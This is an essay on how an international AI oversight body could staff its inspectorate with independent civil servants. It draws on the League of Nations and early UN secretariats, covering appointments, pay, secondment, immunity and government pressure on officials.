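# Staffing international AI oversight bodies with impartial international civil servants

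## What an international civil servant is, and where governments can apply pressure

An international civil servant works for an international organisation and may take instructions only from it. The role dates from 1919, when the founders of the League of Nations gave it a permanent secretariat, a staff separate from the delegates whom member states send to meetings. Most international civil servants do office work, but some belong to an inspectorate, the staff who visit sites and check whether states and companies keep their commitments. The best-known inspectors are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

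Many people have proposed comparable bodies for artificial intelligence. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new institutions. In September 2026, the leaders of some twenty states asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If such a body sent inspectors into a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, someone would have to employ them, and rival states would need a reason to believe their report. Officials in Washington and Beijing could not repeat inspections of developers in each other's countries, so they would have to decide whether to trust the inspectors. The review's introduction lists open design questions, from centralisation to voting rules, but does not include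 staffing.

National officials currently come closest to doing this work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the large laboratories. In the opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complains that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and asks why the other 191 states should go without an assurance that Britain and the United States have. Part of the answer is that an inspection would expose a great deal.

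### What inspecting an AI developer involves

Inspectors would want to see the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Inspectors would use the training records to learn what data went into a model, how long each run lasted and what the developer's own tests found. They would also compare the compute a company operates, meaning its chips and data centres, with the training runs it has declared, because a gap could point to an undeclared model. Finally, they would interview employees, who know which tests the company ran and which results it left out.

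Testing before release covers much less. Under a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026, developers would at first volunteer their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Testers could observe what a model does, but they would depend largely on the developer's account of how it was developed.

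The home state, where the developer is based and whose law governs it, has strong military and economic reasons to care who sees this material. Hassabis wants testers to look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and armed forces have an interest in acquiring some of these and denying them to rivals. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they leave a developer's control. The technology also matters to the American economy. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of interviews by the Wall Street Journal, leaders who favour global controls see Washington as reluctant to confront the risks of a technology that drives American share prices and growth. President Trump told the UN in the same week that the United States would reject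 any globalist plan to control AI.

Trade secrets add another difficulty, because an inspector can memorize a training method and take it to a competitor. Publishing models removes only part of this difficulty. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to models. A company that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but it may still guard its training records and its stock of chips.

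### Delegates, officials on loan, experts and auditors

The kinds of people who could carry out such an inspection differ mainly in whom they answer to. International civil servants answer to the organisation. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, they may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Each of them repeats this promise in a declaration of office, which UN Today's *The meaning of ethics at the UN* reproduces. The historian Gram-Skjoldager, in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, names internationality, independence and loyalty to the organisation as the cornerstones of the service since the League.

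Unlike an international civil servant, a national delegate represents a government, follows its instructions and may properly argue for the national interest. If a government sent delegates to inspect a foreign laboratory, the host would reasonably regard them as that government's agents.

In a secondment, a government lends out an official who expects to return. According to *Secondment from government service*, an entry in a manual on UN employment, the UN appoints and pays the official, who must follow UN rules. The official keeps the right to return to the home government, along with advancement and pension rights there. Because leave from another employer may create a conflict of interest, the UN, the government and the official are supposed to settle the terms in a three-way agreement.

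Independent experts who serve in a personal capacity are neither government representatives nor staff. Consultants are one such group. Under a United Nations document on their use, they may not do the work of a staff member, supervise anyone or represent the organisation. They are not legally UN officials, although the UN can give them a separate status as "experts on mission". An organisation can therefore bring in a specialist quickly, but a specialist on those terms could not run an inspection.

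A private auditor works under contract, often for the company it examines. Hassabis's plan partly resembles this arrangement. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates Wall Street firms with industry funding and under US government oversight. AI laboratories would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It might test models very well, but officials in Beijing would still see it as an American institution funded by the industry.

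### Independence and impartiality

Independence means freedom from instructions, rewards and threats by outside parties, while impartiality means applying the same standard to every party, whatever one's own sympathies. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* list the two separately, along with competence, integrity and discretion, but people combine them in ordinary speech. For example, the plain-language definition of impartiality in UN Today's *How do you define impartiality for international civil servants?* includes both resisting influence by others and treating everybody equally.

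Independence and impartiality are separate qualities, and an official can have one without the other. Suppose an inspector has a permanent contract, and no government pays, calls or threatens her. She is independent, but she is biased if she has believed for years that one country's laboratories are reckless and asks them for raw training logs while accepting a written summary from laboratories elsewhere. An engineer on loan from a ministry that will decide on his next promotion is not independent, but he can still report impartially that a company in his own country left a training run out of its declaration.

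Dag Hammarskjöld, the second UN Secretary-General, gave the best-known account of how people with opinions can act impartially. In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) said that an international civil servant need not be "a neuter", without sympathies or ideals. He argued that officials must know their own reactions and keep them from influencing what they do, as any judge must. Two weeks later he told journalists that no man is neutral but that a man of integrity can take neutral action. In *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*, Corell (2020), a former judge and UN Legal Counsel, accepts the comparison with judges and adds that international judges need even more independence than civil servants.

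The account is persuasive as ethics, but it is less useful to a foreign ministry reading an inspection report, because the ministry cannot observe an inspector's conscience. The ministry wants inspectors to be impartial, but it can check only whether they are independent, by finding out who hired them, who pays them and what happens to them afterwards.

### Six points of pressure

A government that wants to influence an inspection can do so through the inspectors' appointment, pay, next job, access to the site, and exposure to legal action or reprisal, or by controlling the report. A developer can use some of the same means, especially pay and the next job. International organisations have found a safeguard against each kind of pressure, but every safeguard has drawbacks.

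Governments can apply pressure through appointments, because a government that picks the inspectors has little need to instruct them later. In the UN's Preparatory Commission in 1945, one delegation proposed that the UN appoint nobody without the consent of the candidate's own government. It argued that the secretariat could not work without governments' confidence, and that governments would trust people they had approved. Hammarskjöld recounts that the great majority rejected the proposal because a right of consent would let governments put indirect pressure on the Secretary-General. The usual safeguard is that the head of the organisation alone appoints staff, and puts competence and integrity ahead of geographical distribution, the rule that staff should come from many member states.

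Hammarskjöld conceded that the UN could not have an investigating agency like those of national governments, so it had to ask governments about applicants' competence and integrity. This would be a bigger problem for an AI inspectorate, which would need to know whether a candidate also worked for an intelligence service. The governments best able to find out would often have a stake in the result.

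An official who draws a salary or a supplement from a government has a reason to please it. International organisations therefore pay their staff themselves. Many set professional salaries by the Noblemaire principle, under which international pay must match the best-paid national civil service so that the organisation can recruit nationals of every state. This makes staff expensive, and member states can still apply pressure through the budget, which they supply and can withhold from the whole inspectorate. The principle also compares pay only with that of governments, while an AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for the same engineers. Industry funding of the kind Hassabis proposes would ease the shortage of money but make the inspectors dependent on the companies they inspect.

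A government can put pressure on officials who depend on it for their next job. The Preparatory Commission concluded that seconded officials, who are on temporary loan from their governments, could not be expected to put the international interest fully ahead of their own country's while "dependent upon them for their future". The classic remedy is a permanent appointment, which has no end date, so staff don't need any government for their next post. However, governments must then give up good officials for a whole career, and the organisation's staff may fall behind in a field that moves quickly. Hammarskjöld wanted some seconded officials for tasks that called for diplomatic or technical experience. He objected to a large share, "say, in excess of one-third", which was a rule of thumb, and advised against assignments in which an official's nationality might embarrass anyone. In AI, the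 next employer might just as well be a developer, and a permanent contract protects against that pressure only for as long as the inspector chooses to stay.

Even the most independent inspectors cannot do their job if a government keeps them out of a site. The usual safeguard is a treaty in which states accept inspection in advance. The organisation then proposes named inspectors for each state, and the state may object to them. States would be unlikely to sign without a right to object, but they can use it to keep out the inspectors who know most. A legal right to inspect does not guarantee entry either. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was still asking Iran for steps that would let inspectors return to important nuclear sites. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared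 on 12 June 2025, because military attacks prevented the visit planned for the next day. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, but could not establish the size of the stock after that date. Such a gap does not prove diversion, but it leaves other states without the assurance they wanted.

The American government has already restricted which nationalities may use a model. In June 2026 it required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A similar order without an exception for international staff could stop an inspection by foreigners on the day it was due to begin. A home state may be more willing to admit foreign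 inspectors under managed access, which means inspection within agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose. However, a developer could also use those limits to hide things from the inspectors.

Governments and companies can put pressure on officials through legal action or reprisals. If an inspector reports that a company concealed a training run, the company might sue, or the inspector's home state might prosecute the inspector for revealing secrets. Functional immunity protects officials from legal action over what they do in the course of duty, but not over their private conduct. Hammarskjöld explained that the drafters of the UN Charter included it because they foresaw clashes between an official's independent position and the position of the official's own country. Consultants do not count as officials, so experts on short contracts need separate arrangements.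 Immunity can also leave people whom an official wrongs in the course of duty with no court to turn to. Corell raised the question of who supervises international judges, since there are few ways to hold them to account, and the same question applies to inspectors. Immunity also gives little protection against quieter reprisals, such as a closed career at home or trouble for relatives.

**Control of the report.** Governments can still apply pressure after the inspectors have left the site, over what evidence the report includes, who signs it and who may read it. The standard protection is a single line of responsibility, in which inspectors answer to the head of the organisation and only the head answers to the member states. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the UN Charter, delegates rejected a proposal for member states to choose deputy secretaries-general in the same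 way as the Secretary-General. Opponents feared that the deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them. However, a single head takes all the blame. Corell, who served under two Secretaries-General, considers arguments with the major powers inevitable and suggests that they may be a healthy sign.

An oversight body must choose between keeping its inspectors' reports secret and publishing them so that the public can check the evidence. The IAEA's November report on Iran was confidential to member states, and the public learned of its contents through news agencies. Similar confidentiality would protect a developer's trade secrets, but outsiders would have to rely on governments or leaks to learn what the inspectors found. An organisation can also limit its staff to assembling facts and leave every conclusion to the member states, as the League's Assembly wanted its Secretariat to do.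 That gives governments less to attack, but inspectors would still have to judge some matters, such as whether to describe a gap in a training log as a mistake or as concealment.

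## The League of Nations Secretariat, 1919–1940

The League of Nations was the first organisation to try to build a large staff that answered to no government. Over its lifetime it employed more than 4,000 people, who prepared meetings, gathered information and ran programmes on matters such as health, refugees and the drug trade. Because they did not inspect companies or weapons sites, their record offers little evidence about access to sites, but it does offer evidence about almost every rule that organisations still use on appointment, pay, contracts and loyalty.

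### Two plans for the staff

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, provided for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required", but left almost everything else about the staff open. The negotiators at the Paris Peace Conference first wanted a famous statesman to run the League as Chancellor, but the Greek prime minister and the president of Czechoslovakia both turned them down. In February 1919 they dropped the title and began to consider British civil servants, partly because the American delegation wanted an English speaker. *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020) uses the League's archives to show how two of these civil servants came to opposite views of the job.

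Maurice Hankey, Britain's Cabinet Secretary, submitted his plan for the Secretariat on 31 March 1919. He proposed nine Principal Secretaries, one for each state on the League's Council, the small body in which the great powers held permanent seats. Each would run a national section of officials on loan from that state's foreign ministry and be the link with its government. The Secretary-General, with a deputy and a small clerical staff, would serve the nine. Hankey based the plan on the councils through which the Allies had coordinated their war effort. He turned down the post of Secretary-General in April, after Prime Minister Lloyd George apparently asked whether he really wanted to leave the heart of a great empire for "a weak and untried international organ".

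Eric Drummond, a Foreign Office official, accepted the post a week later. The plan he submitted on 31 May divided the staff by subject, with sections such as law, economics and publicity. Officials in the economics section, whatever their nationality, would work on economic problems on behalf of the League. Drummond took some of this from other people's drafts. An American memorandum of 20 May had said that officials should have no relation to their own governments, and a member of the British delegation had suggested officials who were responsible only to the League. In June, Drummond argued that the staff had to be international in their duties, their loyalty and the range of countries they came from. But his own chart reserved posts by nationality: economics and mandates (the former colonies under League supervision) for Englishmen, treaties for an Italian and legal matters for a Dutchman.

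Drummond and Hankey both came out of the British tradition of neutral secretariats that serve ministers, so Drummond's success was not simply an idealist's defeat of a nationalist. Some historians suspect that Hankey preferred national sections because London could go on coordinating them, as it had during the war. Moraes also points out a weakness in Drummond's plan. A national civil service can claim to stand above politics because it serves a state that stands above the parties. No authority stood above the League's members, so it was unclear which an official should obey if the Council, the Assembly of all member states and the Covenant conflicted.

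Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, set out the principles of the new service in a report of May 1920. *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019* (Burley, 2019) quotes the main passage, in which Balfour wrote that no nation or group of nations should have a monopoly in supplying the staff, and that officials, once appointed, "become for the time being the servants only of the League of Nations". The words "for the time being" left open what would happen to officials after they left the League, and this caused trouble for the next twenty years.

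The League's staff regulations turned Balfour's principle into a ban on outside instructions. From 1932 every new official had to sign a declaration of loyalty, promising to serve only the League and take no orders from outside it. According to Burley, a former UN official, Drummond supplied the declaration's wording and the United Nations kept it in 1945.

### Appointment, pay and contracts

Under Article 6 of the Covenant, the Secretary-General appointed the staff with the Council's approval. Drummond could therefore legally refuse a government's candidate, but the great powers dominated the Council, which had to approve his appointments.

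In practice, governments had more influence over appointments to higher posts. Tollardo (2014) explains in *Italy and the League of Nations* that the League recruited through open competitions but often limited a post to nationals of one country. When Drummond had to replace a Member of Section, the rank that did most of the specialist work, he commonly asked the national representatives to suggest someone. Governments put forward the candidates for Under Secretary-General, the rank just below the Secretary-General and his deputy. By an unwritten rule, French and Italian Under Secretaries-General were replaced by someone of the same nationality.

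Pay policy was the most lasting part of the design. A committee of experts introduced the Noblemaire principle in the Noblemaire report of 1921. The committee considered the civil services of the British Empire the best paid in the world, and thought that very high salaries would attract the best candidates and stop them from leaving early. The principle is still in use, but the League itself did not follow it for long. Dykmann (2022) quotes a complaint in a 1944 internal history of the Secretariat that later economies lowered starting salaries and made the posts less attractive to first-class people.

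The Noblemaire report was less successful on contracts. It proposed that higher officials leave after seven years, with very rare exceptions, and give way to someone of another nationality. This would have shared the good posts among more countries. Paul Mantoux, director of the Political Section, raised an objection that applies to any tenure limit. He said that officials would start looking for their next job well before the seven years were up, and that their independence "must inevitably be compromised by the need for finding new situations".

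The League never properly tried the seven-year rule, because exceptions became almost the norm. Senior officials stayed, younger ones could not move up, and when someone left, a compatriot usually took over. In 1933 Drummond went straight from being Secretary-General to being British ambassador in Rome. A suspicious government could reasonably have wondered about his conduct at the League, though the appointment proves nothing about it.

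### Who held the posts

UN Today reports that the permanent staff came from 15 countries in 1920 and 43 in 1938. Over the same period, the share of member states with at least one national on the staff rose from 36 to 62 per cent.

Counting nationalities also doesn't show rank. In April 1927 the division that did clerical work had 125 British, 81 French and 14 Italian staff, according to Tollardo. Much of this imbalance arose because the League worked in English and French, but language doesn't account for who held the top posts. Ikonomou, a historian of the League, notes that in 1929–30 nationals of the five permanent members of the Council held all five principal posts. Drummond was British and his deputy, Joseph Avenol, was French. The three Under Secretaries-General were German, Italian and Japanese.

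Ikonomou describes the Under Secretaries-General as holding "essentially 'ambassadorial positions'". Their most important function was to show, by their presence, that their country had normal relations with the League. When Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union left, their nationals in these posts left too. So although Drummond's plan had won in 1919, the Under Secretaries-General resembled the national secretaries Hankey had proposed.

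Drummond had little room for manoeuvre because the Secretariat needed the great powers' money and goodwill, and he secured some of that goodwill by giving them senior posts. Dykmann therefore doubts that he could ever have had the "absolute autonomy" some historians ascribe to him. Drummond also had prejudices and was reluctant to hire many non-Europeans. Candidates from outside the West did better if they had a Western degree. Women made up almost half the staff, but only 17 reached the rank of section member, compared with 213 men.

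### The dispute of 1930

By 1928 critics were complaining in the press that the Secretariat was becoming more political and more national. The Assembly of 1929 appointed a Committee of Thirteen to examine the Secretariat's organisation. When the committee met in June 1930, two members, Count Bernstorff of Germany and Gallavresi of Italy, were outvoted on every point and wrote a minority report.

The majority wanted long-term contracts, a pension scheme and more Under Secretaries-General. According to The Spectator's *The League Secretariat*, it preferred the new ones to come from countries without a permanent seat on the Council. The case for a permanent career followed from Mantoux's objection, but it was also practical. Henri Vilatte, the League's personnel chief and the author of the 1944 history, recalled that officials compared themselves with civil servants at home and found they had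 worse promotion prospects and less secure jobs and pensions. He thought this endangered the staff's independence and quality.

Bernstorff and Gallavresi opposed long-term contracts for everyone except translators and technicians. They also wanted to abolish the post of Deputy Secretary-General and have the Secretary-General run the organisation jointly with the Under Secretaries-General. The Spectator saw this as an attempt to destroy the international civil service and replace it with national delegates on loan.

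The Italian government defended its position more bluntly. The Taranaki Daily News' *League of Nations* (1930), a summary of a Manchester Guardian report, gives its argument. Italy claimed that real specialists did not want to spend their lives in an international bureaucracy. It also argued that good officials had no reason to fear their contracts would end, but that nobody could get rid of mediocre ones under permanent contracts. Italy added that Britain and France held 40 per cent of the higher posts, and that Drummond and Avenol together dominated the Secretariat.

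Germany's own figures undermine the complaint about numbers. In February 1930 Ernst von Weizsäcker, who ran the League section of the German Foreign Ministry, circulated a count of officials by nationality to colleagues who believed that Geneva discriminated against them. *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (Lee, 1977) compared Weizsäcker's count with the League's confidential staff lists.

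| Nationality | Weizsäcker's count, February 1930 | League staff lists for 1929, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| British | 11 | 10 |
| French | 9 | 8 |
| German | 9 | 9 |
| Italian | 11 | no more than 9 |

Both counts must leave out the clerical staff, among whom the British and French were far more numerous. The counts differ enough on Italy to affect any judgment of how well it did. In both, Germany had at least as many officials at this level as France within a few years of joining in 1926.

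The Germans had a better case about rank, since all but one of their officials were ordinary Members of Section. Weizsäcker attributed this to Germany's late entry, after others had filled the important posts, and pointed out that Germans worked in nearly every section that mattered to Berlin. But Lee notes that directors and heads of section did the real administrative work, so a country without any was at a disadvantage.

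Italy's figure of 40 per cent happens to match the British and French share of the five principal posts. Italy, Germany and Japan held the other three, so the percentage alone is poor evidence of exclusion. It mattered more that Britain and France held the top two posts and nobody expected them to give these up. The minority proposed joint management by the Under Secretaries-General, which would have shared control among the great powers without opening the top posts to everybody. Lee describes the plan as a "fortification of privilege". The smaller states, which Germany had hoped to win over, voted with the majority.

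There is little evidence that permanence produced the mediocre officials. In 1931 Drummond complained to the German foreign minister that only one of the Germans in the Secretariat was first-class. Albert Dufour-Feronce, the German Under Secretary-General, was a good talker but a weak analyst, and Berlin sent a younger man to support him. Almost all the Germans had their Foreign Ministry's confidence, and most came from that ministry or a related one. Drummond was hardly neutral, but the officials he criticized were on limited contracts, and their government had helped to choose them. The Italians had a stronger case when they said that officials who never leave are a problem, since Vilatte's history acknowledges that such officials blocked the promotion of younger colleagues.

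The majority also had interests at stake. British and French delegates led the push for more Under Secretaries-General, which would have made the German, Italian and Japanese ones less important without changing the two highest posts. The argument that secure officials are harder to influence is still sound. However, a permanent contract protects whoever holds the post, and the majority's plan did not stop governments from choosing that person.

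The Assembly adopted the long-term contracts and pensions in September 1930, after Germany accepted them in exchange for a further review of the top posts. The Assembly did not settle the rules for those posts until October 1932. From then on, there would be two Deputy Secretaries-General, and either one of them or the Secretary-General had to come from a state without a permanent Council seat. No state could have more than two nationals at director level or above. Italy, which had complained of other countries' dominance, held three such posts and was therefore over the limit. Because existing contracts remained in force, the third Italian did not leave until 1935.

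In the same negotiations, governments chose Drummond's successor as part of a trade in other staff posts. Germany agreed to Avenol on two conditions: that the new limit apply without exceptions, which would force out a French director, and that a German take over the League's economic and financial sections. A German and a French delegate closed the deal on 15 October 1932 in a 45-minute conversation that Drummond had arranged in his own office.

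### The Italian officials

More than 170 Italians worked for the Secretariat between 1920 and 1937, 37 of them in senior positions. Tollardo's study of them is the most detailed account of what happened when a government tried to control its nationals inside the League.

The Italian government worked mainly through the Italian Under Secretary-General. The first, Dionisio Anzilotti, was an eminent lawyer with little interest in politics at the League. His successor, Bernardo Attolico, had worked on Allied supply during the war. In 1927 Mussolini moved Attolico to the embassy in Rio de Janeiro and replaced him with Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, who had been Mussolini's chief of staff since 1922. Alexander Loveday, a director at the League, later wrote that Italy "did insist and was allowed to insist" on a government nominee who belonged to the Fascist Party.

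Paulucci pressed the other Italians to conform to the regime. Ikonomou lists him as head of internal administration, the office that the Noblemaire report had wanted to put in charge of discipline and staff questions, so he was well placed to do it. In his official League portrait he wears a Fascist pin. Italian Fascists and anti-Fascists had already fought in Geneva in June 1926, before he arrived, and many of the Fascists were League officials. One Italian official, Giuseppe Rocca, gave up his post and fled to America after Fascists threatened him. Tollardo concludes that Drummond tolerated the disruption to avoid upsetting Italy, the League's third most powerful member.

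Many Italian, German and Japanese officials stayed on the staff lists of their home ministries without the Secretary-General's official knowledge. This was worse than an open secondment, in which everybody knows who has lent the official and on what terms. Egon Ranshofen-Wertheimer, a former League official who wrote the standard account of the Secretariat, said that these officials worked "with one eye constantly on the pleasure of their governments".

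Some Scandinavian diplomats had the same arrangement, and it bothered nobody, because their governments' policies never clashed with the League's aims. An organisation can therefore go for years without noticing that its staff are not independent, until a government wants something that the organisation does not. In an inspectorate, that would happen when inspectors reported a finding that a government did not want.

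The declaration of loyalty did not change much. Alberto Berio, an Italian diplomat who signed it in 1934, described it as an unnatural effort to create a kind of person who forgets his own country. Tollardo calls the international loyalty of the Italians a farce in practice. But her individual cases are more mixed, and she describes Pietro Stoppani, who directed the League's work on economic relations, as an internationalist.

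Drummond did once refuse a candidate. In September 1932 Mussolini told him that he wanted Giacinto Auriti, the ambassador in Vienna, to succeed Paulucci. Rome then announced the appointment before the League had agreed to it. Drummond told Mussolini in person that the Secretary-General chose his own colleagues, and that the announcement had made Auriti unacceptable. Mussolini accepted Drummond's suggestion, Massimo Pilotti, a lawyer and a less fervent Fascist. The episode suggests that a Secretary-General who was willing to use the power of appointment could block a government's choice. But Paulucci had by then served for more than five years, Drummond was objecting to a breach of procedure, and the replacement was another Italian.

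Italy left the League in December 1937. The Dominion's *Italians at Geneva* (1937), a press report dated 19 December, describes how the Italian consulate called the remaining Italian officials to a meeting and asked them to resign. They were told that nobody would pressure them, but that they "would have to take the consequences" if they stayed.

Two days later a British minister told the House of Commons that some of the Italians had recently submitted their resignations, according to Hansard (1937). Pilotti, by then a Deputy Secretary-General, was among those who resigned. But one or two Germans and a Japanese official were still working in Geneva, years after their countries had left the League, and Stoppani remained a director until 1939. Under a League contract, an official could defy his government and still be paid, but the League could not protect him or his family at home.

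### Avenol in 1940

Avenol, a French economist and civil servant, became Secretary-General in 1933. After Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in 1935, the League's members imposed sanctions on Italy. Avenol worked against the sanctions behind the scenes. Gram-Skjoldager recounts that he also tried to have Abyssinia expelled from the League.

By the summer of 1940, France had fallen, German troops were close to the Swiss border, and Avenol was sure that Germany would win. He had already dismissed most of the staff. Now he approached the new Vichy government, hoping that the League could work with the Axis powers on a new European order. His deputy, Sean Lester, opposed him. On 17 July Lester wrote in his diary that Avenol had offered him unlimited holiday on full pay and a chance to get home to Ireland. Lester stayed, and the few remaining senior officials supported him. Avenol's plans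 failed and he resigned. Lester took over and kept the League running through the war with about a hundred people.

Most historians have seen Avenol as a French nationalist who should never have held an international post. Moraes thinks he was an internationalist of another kind, who had proposed an integrated Europe without Britain and America some years before the Germans took up the idea. If Moraes is right, the case is more awkward for anyone designing an independent staff, because a ban on outside instructions is of little use against a man who acts on his own convictions. The usual arrangement, in which all officials answer to one head, made things worse, because the staff had nobody above Avenol in Geneva to turn to. His deputy saved the organisation by refusing a very good offer.

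### What better staffing could not have changed

The League is known mainly for failing to stop the aggression of the 1930s. Avenol's manoeuvres over Abyssinia were a failure of the Secretariat's staff, but governments had to decide on sanctions and enforce them. The Secretary-General had no right to take political initiatives of his own, so a loyal one could have done little more than give honest advice. Rules about staff contracts or oaths would not have changed Mussolini's mind either. On Tollardo's account, he began to look for other ways of getting colonial gains at the end of 1932, when he saw that the League would not provide them.

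Germany's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its diplomats had spent years demanding better posts, and in 1932 they got the economic and financial sections for Ernst Trendelenburg, one of the country's most powerful economic officials. He left in 1933, the year Germany announced its withdrawal from the League. Senior posts may persuade a government that already wants to cooperate to take part, but they did not keep Germany in the League once it had decided to leave.

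The staff's performance in quieter areas is harder to judge. Vilatte claims that the Secretariat resisted pressure from states better than a smaller and less varied body could have done, but he had run its personnel office and was writing as the Allies prepared its successor. Most of the other favourable accounts also come from former officials. Dykmann suggests that the Secretariat ran smoothly in its first decade because its officials were mostly Europeans who shared a social background and a postwar belief in international cooperation. An inspectorate whose reports had to convince both Washington and Beijing would have to recruit well beyond such a group, and could not rely on a shared outlook to make up for weak rules.

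## The United Nations Secretariat: loyalty investigations, secondment and the Soviet challenge

The founders of the United Nations adopted the League's idea of an independent staff while mentioning the League as little as possible. Auberer (2016), in *Digesting the League of Nations*, describes how a group of former League officials, chaired by Drummond, spent part of the war writing up the lessons of their service. About 200 League staff moved to the UN in 1946. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States jointly proposed a ban on outside instructions that followed the League's staff regulations almost word for word. The conference accepted it unanimously. Within sixteen years, two of the four sponsors had put the ban under severe strain. American authorities wanted a say in which Americans the UN employed, and the Soviet government denied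 that an impartial official could exist.

### What the Charter asks of staff and governments

The first half of Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars staff from taking outside instructions. In the second half, every member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence how staff carry them out. The League's staff regulations had bound only the officials. Hammarskjöld attributed the addition of the governments' promise to the behaviour of German and Italian Fascists at the League, which had shown how national pressure could undermine an official's loyalty. However, Article 100 contains no penalty for a government that breaks its promise and no procedure for deciding whether it has.

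Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff under regulations that the General Assembly sets. The League's Secretary-General had needed the Council's approval for appointments, and by dropping that requirement the Charter removed the great powers' formal say over individual officials. The article makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" and gives only "due regard" to recruiting from many countries. Hammarskjöld added that the drafters never meant geographical recruitment to provide political or ideological representation.

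Article 105 gives officials the privileges and immunities they need to do their work independently. The UN itself is also immune from suit in national courts, so a dismissed official cannot sue it there. The UN therefore had to provide a court of its own, and the General Assembly created the Administrative Tribunal in 1949.

The Secretary-General had less protection than the staff. The San Francisco conference rejected a three-year term because it might weaken his independence, but it kept the Security Council's role in the selection, so any permanent member could veto a candidate. Hammarskjöld thought this logical for an office with political duties, but it meant that every Secretary-General needed the consent of the governments best able to put pressure on him to be appointed.

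The Preparatory Commission, which drew up the UN's working rules in London later in 1945, refused to give governments a similar veto over the hiring of their nationals. The delegation that wanted the veto had promised that governments would respect officials' international responsibilities after approving their appointments, but most members thought the veto would do its harm earlier, when candidates were chosen.

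Governments kept seeking the same influence in other ways. Hammarskjöld recalled that some tried to reintroduce government clearance of their nationals before the UN hired them. Others demanded the dismissal of officials they considered unrepresentative of their country for political, racial or cultural reasons.

### The American loyalty investigations

In 1952 and 1953, several American authorities investigated the loyalty of US citizens working at UN headquarters in New York, and the investigations drew a great deal of publicity. According to Hammarskjöld, the charges concerned a small number of people and rested largely on inference, with little direct evidence.

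Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, dismissed a number of American officials who had refused to answer questions from a Senate subcommittee, invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Some of them had permanent contracts. An official might stay silent to hide espionage, but also to avoid naming friends or discussing lawful political activity, so Lie could infer very little about anyone's conduct at the UN from silence alone.

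Lie had asked a commission of jurists for advice, which the preamble to the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) summarises. The jurists advised him to refuse to employ, or to dismiss, any American who he had reasonable grounds to believe "has been, is, or is likely to be" engaged in espionage or subversion against the United States. They said that the US government should give him the information he needed to decide, and that all member states should recognise that the decision was his and that he answered for it only to the General Assembly.

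Under the jurists' advice, the Secretary-General remained in charge but would have to predict behaviour, because the advice covered people who were merely likely to become disloyal. Only a government's security services could supply most of the evidence for such a prediction. Even so, many Americans thought the jurists had settled the matter. According to *U.N. Judgment Day*, a critical American account, the press and senior officials believed in December 1952 that the report offered a "satisfactory solution".

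On 9 January 1953, President Truman set up a screening system based on the jurists' advice, and later presidents amended it. Under the amended system, the UN first sent the State Department the names of its American staff and candidates. For most posts, investigators then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies. If they found "derogatory" information, the FBI carried out a full field investigation, and its report went to a loyalty board of at least three US government employees.

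The person under investigation could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine those who testified in support of the allegations. But the board could rely on confidential information without disclosing it. It sent an advisory opinion to the Secretary of State, who passed it to the Secretary-General. Officials could send him damaging material before the hearing had finished.

The board asked whether the evidence as a whole left reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty to the US government, rather than applying the jurists' test. Someone could fail the board's standard without any evidence of spying or subversion. The standard also fits badly with an international post, because under Article 100, officials are meant to put the organisation first in their work. An American who reported honestly on an American violation might look disloyal in Washington for doing their UN job.

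The Secretary-General did set a limit, arguing that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion, or on a conclusion whose evidence he could not see, would mean taking instructions in breach of Article 100. Hammarskjöld said that the United States accepted this principle in the procedures it set up. The order establishing those procedures only partly supports his claim. It left the final decision to the Secretary-General, but the board gave its reasons only "in as much detail as the Board determines that security considerations permit", so he could still receive a conclusion without the evidence that mattered.

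Hammarskjöld succeeded Lie in April 1953 and inherited the dispute, so his lecture partly defends his own record. Writers have disagreed about how well he handled the dispute. Goodrich (1974), in *Hammarskjold, the UN, and the Office of the Secretary-General*, refers readers to a sympathetic account by Hammarskjöld's biographer Urquhart and a critical one in Shirley Hazzard's *Defeat of an Ideal*.

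### The tribunal's awards and the Court's opinion of 1954

Dismissed officials took their cases to the Administrative Tribunal, which awarded compensation in eleven of them. The Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay the awards, an average of about $16,300 each. Some governments argued that the Assembly could refuse to pay. On 9 December 1953 the Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court.

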